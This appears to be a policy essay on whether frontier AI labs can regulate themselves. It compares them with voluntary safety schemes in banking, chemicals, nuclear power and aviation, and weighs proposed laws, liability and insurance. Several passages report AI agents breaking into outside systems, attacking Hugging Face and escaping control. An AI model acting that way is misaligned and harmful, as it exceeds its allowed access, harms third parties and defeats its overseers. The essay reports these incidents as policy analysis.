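In 2004 the SEC invited the biggest investment banks to accept voluntary supervision of their whole business, and five did. By September 2008 Bear Stearns had collapsed and been rescued, and Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". He partly blamed the banks' freedom to withdraw whenever they liked. Anthropic's arrangement with its embedded evaluators has the same weakness, because Anthropic can end it at will.

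Aircraft certification has the longest record of success and one notorious failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's own engineers approve technical data on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. In 2011 the spill commission cited this as a good way for government and industry to share experts. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by about 97%, though much of that was due to better engines, radar and training.

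In 2011 Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for a House committee found that Boeing had been under intense pressure to keep up with Airbus, that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Congress tightened the rules on delegating FAA work to manufacturers in 2020.

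The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX from flying, but it relied on Boeing to tell it what the software did. An AI regulator would rely even more on the labs, since few people outside them understand the newest models. Who hired the people checking the models, and whether their careers depended on the company, would matter a great deal.

### How frontier AI compares

Five conditions seem to separate the schemes that worked from those that didn't. The table compares the frontier labs with the two industries that make the clearest contrast.

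| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 160 members | 26 utilities in 2011 | Fewer than ten |
| Visible performance | Toxic emissions, which the law made public | Regular inspections by peers and government | Released models, plus whatever labs disclose or let evaluators see |
| Shared blame | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Partial |
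| Power to punish | Expulsion, which the association never used | Insurance costs, pressure from peers, referral to the regulator | Almost none within the industry |
| Credible threat of law | Pollution laws, but no agency enforcing the codes | An agency that could close a plant | Mostly duties to publish and report |

The labs' strongest advantage for self-regulation is their small number. Fewer than ten companies can watch one another more easily than 160 can, and the labs' leaders already talk. But the nuclear utilities hardly competed with one another, an advantage the labs lack. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices the government controlled, so they could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival, and could share safety methods freely. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raises this objection to copying INPO in the oil industry, where companies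 guard their technology and joint action by executives invites antitrust trouble. An agreement among AI labs to slow down would carry a greater antitrust risk, since competitors who jointly delay their products are restricting supply.

Outsiders can see much less of a lab's performance than of a chemical plant's. A law already required every chemical plant to report its emissions, and without that data King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care was failing. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on the White House commitments, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This looks like the reverse of Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier than average. But the scores reward disclosure, and chemical companies might also have scored well on that.

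Blame for an AI accident may not spread far enough to make the labs police each other. In other industries, one company's failure can do serious harm to its rivals. Barnett and King cite research in which General Motors' shareholders lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company's own shareholders did. But a company can also gain from a rival's trouble, as when Claude climbed the app charts after OpenAI's deal with the Defense Department. A lab that markets itself as the careful one may even expect to gain from another lab's accident, if the public can tell them apart.

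An industry body has few ways to punish a lab that misbehaves unless an insurer or regulator backs it. The Frontier Model Forum can exclude a member, but that member would keep its customers and chips. The labs also lobby on the rules they would have to follow, so standards written by their own forum could gradually come to require only what every member already does, as the oil industry's did.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the pace of change. An inspector who returns to a reactor after two years finds much the same machine, while a lab can go through several generations of models in that time, each with abilities its makers did not fully predict. Self-regulation can cross borders. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War formed a worldwide association whose members inspect one another's plants. But they acted after an accident,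 as the chemical companies and the American utilities had. Three Mile Island frightened the American nuclear industry into reform even though it released little radiation and researchers found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The first AI accident to frighten every lab may do far more damage than Three Mile Island did.

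## The case for legal limits and the objections to it

In other industries, self-regulation worked best when a government or an insurer backed it. Law could add several things that the frontier labs' promises lack. Some would help when a lab knows the safer course but has a financial reason not to take it (a profit problem), and others would help when the people who would act on a danger don't know about it (an information problem).

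| What a law can do | Why a promise falls short | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bind every rival on the same day | A lab can promise only for itself | Profit |
| Outlast a new chief executive or a bad quarter | A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 | Profit |
| Compel disclosure | A lab chooses what to publish | Information |
| Punish | Customers and staff can leave, but only if they hear of the breach | Profit |
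| Permit rivals to slow down together | Their agreement might break antitrust law | Profit |

A lab may miss a risk or knowingly accept it, and a remedy for one problem may do little for the other. A large fine won't make a lab fix a flaw that nobody has found, and a published risk report won't slow a lab whose managers already accept the risk. A law also can't compel a lab to share what it doesn't know. Lifland thinks that, with risk assessment in its current state, contested judgement calls are unavoidable if the government can block models. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

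### What binds the labs in December 2026

Most of the American rules require disclosure. The table gives training thresholds in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), the usual measure of the computing used to train a model.

| | Models or companies covered | Main duties | Can it stop a model? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | No | $1 million per violation |
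| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these models since August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
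| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | The companies that signed | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | No | None |

A $1 million fine is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone won't deter a lab that expects a delay to cost billions. California's SB 53 matters more for requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which turns part of a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But a developer can weaken its framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

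The EU has much stronger powers, including fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion, based on its annualised revenue. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents broke into outside systems.

Even so, the Commission depends on companies to report their own incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on how one reads the Act's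 definition of a serious incident. That definition is based largely on the harm caused, so a company could argue that an escape which did little damage doesn't count.

The Commerce Department, rather than a state or the EU, imposed the toughest restriction on an American lab in 2026. On 12 June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had set up a "voluntary framework" for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

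The US government can already stop a release when it wants to, but it has no public standard for doing so. The Information reported that, as of early November, the government was refusing to release information about the framework. Labs can't prepare for a standard they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are responding to danger or acting on a grudge.

The White House Accord of 29 September is more open but weaker. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the deal as "morally binding" and says it leaves room for federal legislation later.

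On 3 December the White House added deadlines, and according to Reuters, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check at a minimum. A company that misses either date faces no penalty, and in Gan's model audits of this kind don't slow the race.

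### Amodei's five principles

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November would go well beyond any of these. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or private bodies they license would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices from the inside.
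- A significantly more capable model could not help improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Risk assessments, testing and evaluators mainly address the information problem. The waiting period and the power to block models address the profit problem, because they would hold back every American lab at once.

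The wait targets recursive self-improvement. During the wait, a lab could use only its older model to help design later ones, while people studied the new model.

The rule would be hard to write. A lab could release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, and never have to wait. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that it covers every incremental improvement. An inspector would also have to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, even though a better training method can serve both.

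Lifland would rather cap the computing power labs may spend on AI research than block models that lack good enough safeguards. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge a safety argument. The cap is similar to the common rule in Gan's model, which limits the share of computing power each lab spends on capability research. But a cap restricts safe and dangerous projects alike, and labs would still make progress by finding methods that need less computing power.

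### OpenAI's thresholds and Sanders's ban

OpenAI's proposal of the same day would let limits on AI's abilities loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since most other safeguards depend on someone noticing when a model misbehaves.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and a better model has a lower score. Labs could compare their models by all calculating perplexity on the same text. But perplexity tracks general ability, not danger, and the later stages of training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its score.

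Constantin also notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI's mid-2026 legislative framework had the same gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described federal pre-emption of state laws in much more detail than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress enacted the finished parts first, companies would escape state laws before the federal system could work.

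Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the most advanced AI. Under a ban, regulators wouldn't have to decide whether each new model was safe enough, and labs couldn't weaken the ban by arguing over every test. Legislators would still have to define what they were banning and decide what evidence would end the ban.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible, which makes an indefinite pause seem impractical to those who share it. Häggström argues that slowing down is not enough. He compares developing AI to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge should stop rather than slow from 90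 to 50 km/h.

Lifland also wants an early pause, but as a first step. The United States would pause AI research to gain time and show China that it was serious, then negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

### Permission to slow down together

The labs could try to agree on a pace of development without waiting for Congress, but antitrust law might forbid it. Arguing that the agreement protects the public would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional engineers' rule against competitive bidding, even though the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

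A narrow antitrust exemption might let labs share test results, security warnings and safety methods, much of which is probably legal already. A broad one would let them agree on when to train or release models. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks opposes suspending antitrust law for the labs "so you can form a cartel". He told the labs they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing with each other not to build it.

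Sacks is right that a lab doesn't need an antitrust exemption to slow down by itself. But antitrust law might prohibit an agreement between labs, and in the economic models one lab acting alone achieves much less than labs acting together. His worry about a cartel is also reasonable, because labs that delayed their next models together could charge high prices for the current ones for longer. Requiring an official to approve the terms, publish them and set an end date could reduce that danger. A law that imposed the delay directly would need no exemption, because each company would just be obeying the law.

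### Liability, insurance and supervised self-regulation

Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs, and that no approval process should replace liability. Courts don't have to predict which model will be dangerous, since they act after someone has been hurt. Lawsuits also don't burden a small firm whose product is harmless.

Constantin points out that Europe is strengthening liability too. From 9 December 2026, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the rules compensate individuals, not businesses, so they wouldn't have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it. They also apply only to products a company has put on the market, so they wouldn't cover most accidents with a model that a lab uses only internally. Europe's example only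 partly supports Sacks, since the EU can restrict a dangerous model as well as make its developer pay.

Amodei wants ordinary fault-based liability to continue alongside regulation, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit just by showing it had complied with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough alone. The reason is the judgment-proof problem: a lab that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, however good the courts are. Regulation can also strengthen liability, because a court can use a published safety standard to judge whether a lab was careless.

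Compulsory insurance would make labs pay each year for the risk of a future loss. Suppose each lab had to carry $50 billion of cover, and an insurer put the chance of a full claim at 2% a year. The premium would be about $1 billion before the insurer's expenses and profit. A lab that convinced the insurer it had halved the risk would save $500 million a year. The insurer would want to inspect the lab before offering that discount, which would also address some of the information problem.

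The weakness of insurance is that the premium would reflect only the insured part of the harm. Coverage of $50 billion would be 0.5% of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster, and no private insurer could cover the rest. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and nobody has records of past AI catastrophes. Insurance therefore seems best suited to accidents that are serious but not ruinous, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a few large companies.

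Under supervised self-regulation, private bodies would do most of the checking and a government agency would oversee them. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggested letting private evaluators test models if the government authorised and inspected the evaluators. They would bring skills that agencies lack, but labs might pick lenient evaluators if given the choice. An agency could prevent this by assigning an evaluator to each lab and charging the lab a fee.

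Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator at the next desk with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If the evaluator earns as much as Anthropic's staff, the money may come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf notes that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and he compares a voluntary arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

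The most serious defect in the current arrangement is that a lab can dismiss its evaluators, and a law could remove that power. It could also make evaluators wait a year or two before taking a job at a lab they had inspected. But labs would still pay more than evaluators earn, and government inspectors would also be tempted by jobs there.

### Regulatory capture and small firms

The economic basis for the charge of regulatory capture is that fixed compliance costs burden small developers more than large ones. If a new law cost every covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. Sacks calls such costs "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to VandeHei and Allen, and says Amodei's plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Anthropic could gain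 from such a law even if its argument were entirely sincere.

Sacks objects more specifically to a draft bill that was circulating in Congress in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wrote the bill, and that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. By Sacks's figures, leading models now use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). As chips get cheaper, more start-ups will exceed the threshold even though their models are no closer to the frontier.

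This is a good objection to that threshold but a weaker one to legal limits in general. Congress could set the line at 10²⁷ operations, raise it regularly, or, as California does, exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. But smaller models can also be dangerous, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, and better training methods will let developers do more with the same amount of computing. Legislators therefore have to choose between burdening some harmless firms and missing some dangerous models.

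Supporters of regulation worry about capture too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable under its existing powers.

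One way to check a proposal for regulatory capture is to ask which parts would hurt the company behind it. A duty to publish reports that Anthropic already writes would place almost no burden on it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict Anthropic more than the 14 days it has chosen for itself, and would restrict the lab with the best model most. The wait is hard to explain as an attempt to burden start-ups, since few of them use their own frontier models to build the next ones.

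Pre-emption could leave the labs freer than before if a weak federal law cancelled stronger state laws. Anthropic's legislative framework, which accompanied Amodei's June essay, accepts pre-emption if it is "surgical" and covers only the safety functions in the federal law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by November Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". A company that wanted a weak national law to protect it from the states would not ask for a floor.

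### Chinese rivals and open-weight models

An American law can't directly control what a lab in Beijing does. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, an authoritarian government could end up controlling the most powerful AI, and its developers may be no more careful than American ones. The world would then face the same danger a little later, and democracies would have less say over how to handle it. Amodei shares this fear, which is why he wants to keep export controls on advanced chips.

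The objection is a reason to limit how long a law delays American labs, but it doesn't rule out every law. If American labs were nine months ahead, a rule that delayed them by two to five months would still leave them ahead. Incident reports and outside testing should take even less time. Rules that protect model weights from theft would help preserve the lead, because a Chinese lab that stole a model would catch up at once. Slower American progress may also slow Chinese labs to the extent that they learn from American models.

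The objection is harder to answer for people who think the danger is greater. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. So he thinks a domestic law can't be enough and the United States needs an agreement with China. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it falls far short of an agreement each could verify.

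Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a similar gap. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, and users can often remove its safeguards. If a law delays the leading American models or makes them refuse more requests, some customers will switch to an open model from abroad, moving the risk to where regulators can see less of it.

That is a strong argument against relying on filters and refusals alone, but a weaker one against testing before release, which matters most when a developer can't take a model back. A delay can also help even if an open model catches up within a year. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that software makers could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and a legal delay could serve the same purpose. But a delay helps only if people use the time to prepare, and they may not.

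### Rules that age, and governments that race

In June, Amodei gave two reasons why early regulation often fails. Regulators usually know less than companies about the trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. They also face the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and hard to control once they are obvious. He feared that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would have produced pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks.

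The EU's threshold shows how quickly a numerical limit can become outdated. When European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in late 2023, only a handful of models were that large. Amodei's proposals have also changed quickly. In June he proposed mandatory testing in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research) and government power to block releases. Five months later he had added a waiting period and government power over training.

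Legislators could write the goals into law and let an agency update the numbers, as Amodei proposes for the waiting period. This would help keep the law from becoming outdated, but it would give officials more discretion, which is risky because governments have their own reasons to race. They want AI for their armed forces, economic growth and prestige. Martin reports a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt the whole economy and the politicians in charge of it.

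The US government's record in 2026 strengthens this objection. It punished Anthropic for refusing certain military uses of Claude, then forced the company to withdraw two models under a process it would not explain. Sacks, one of the president's main advisers on AI, told CBS News that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). An agency under such an administration might approve everything, or use its power against companies that annoyed the president.

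Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help. So would letting states go further than the federal government, because then a single lenient agency could not remove every safeguard. These measures would do little about the government's own military projects, which legislatures and courts find hard to supervise. Still, the government was involved in the labs' decisions in June even without a statute, and because there was no statute, nobody outside could see the rules.

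### The price of waiting

If AI does as much for medicine as its developers hope, a law that delays it will lead to deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this objection seriously.

Suppose AI would eventually save two million lives a year, and a law delays everything by three months. During the delay, 500,000 people die whom AI would have saved. If the worst realistic disaster would kill all eight billion people, the law saves more lives than are lost, on average, if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one in 16,000. If the worst realistic disaster would kill five million people, the law has to lower its chance by more than ten percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a three-month delay. People who agree about the benefits of AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the law because they disagree about the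 worst case.

Governments could make up some of the lost time by approving drugs faster. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants agencies to speed this up when AI makes drugs safer and more predictable. Cutting that time by a tenth would save eight or nine months, more than a 90-day wait would delay each new drug. But legislators could regulate AI without reforming drug approval, and patients would then face the full delay.

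### How far the profit argument goes

The profit motive is a reason to have some limits that a lab can't remove when they become expensive. A lab that would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster, and would gain a lot by beating its competitors, is a poor judge of when to stop. This applies most clearly to rare catastrophes. For everyday uses, the benefits that a lab can't charge for may outweigh the harms it doesn't pay for, so a law that slowed those uses could make people worse off.

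But the argument doesn't show which constraint to choose. Liability, insurance, inspection, a waiting period and a ban would all change what a lab gains by hurrying. The choice depends on questions such as whether a court could trace the harm, whether an insurer could pay for it, and whether officials could recognise a dangerous model before its release.

The labs' profit motive also doesn't determine how strict the constraint on them should be, including whether a lab should wait 14 days, 90 days or ten years. Two people can agree completely about the labs' incentives and still want different constraints. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand may want incident reports and lawsuits, while someone who puts it at one in four may want Sanders's ban.

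A lab might also go too fast for reasons other than profit. A charity or a government laboratory could race for prestige or national security, and a careful lab with no interest in money could still misjudge its own model. Compulsory disclosure and evaluators whom the lab can't dismiss would help in all these cases. They would take far less time than a long pause, and their evidence would help people decide whether a long pause was necessary.
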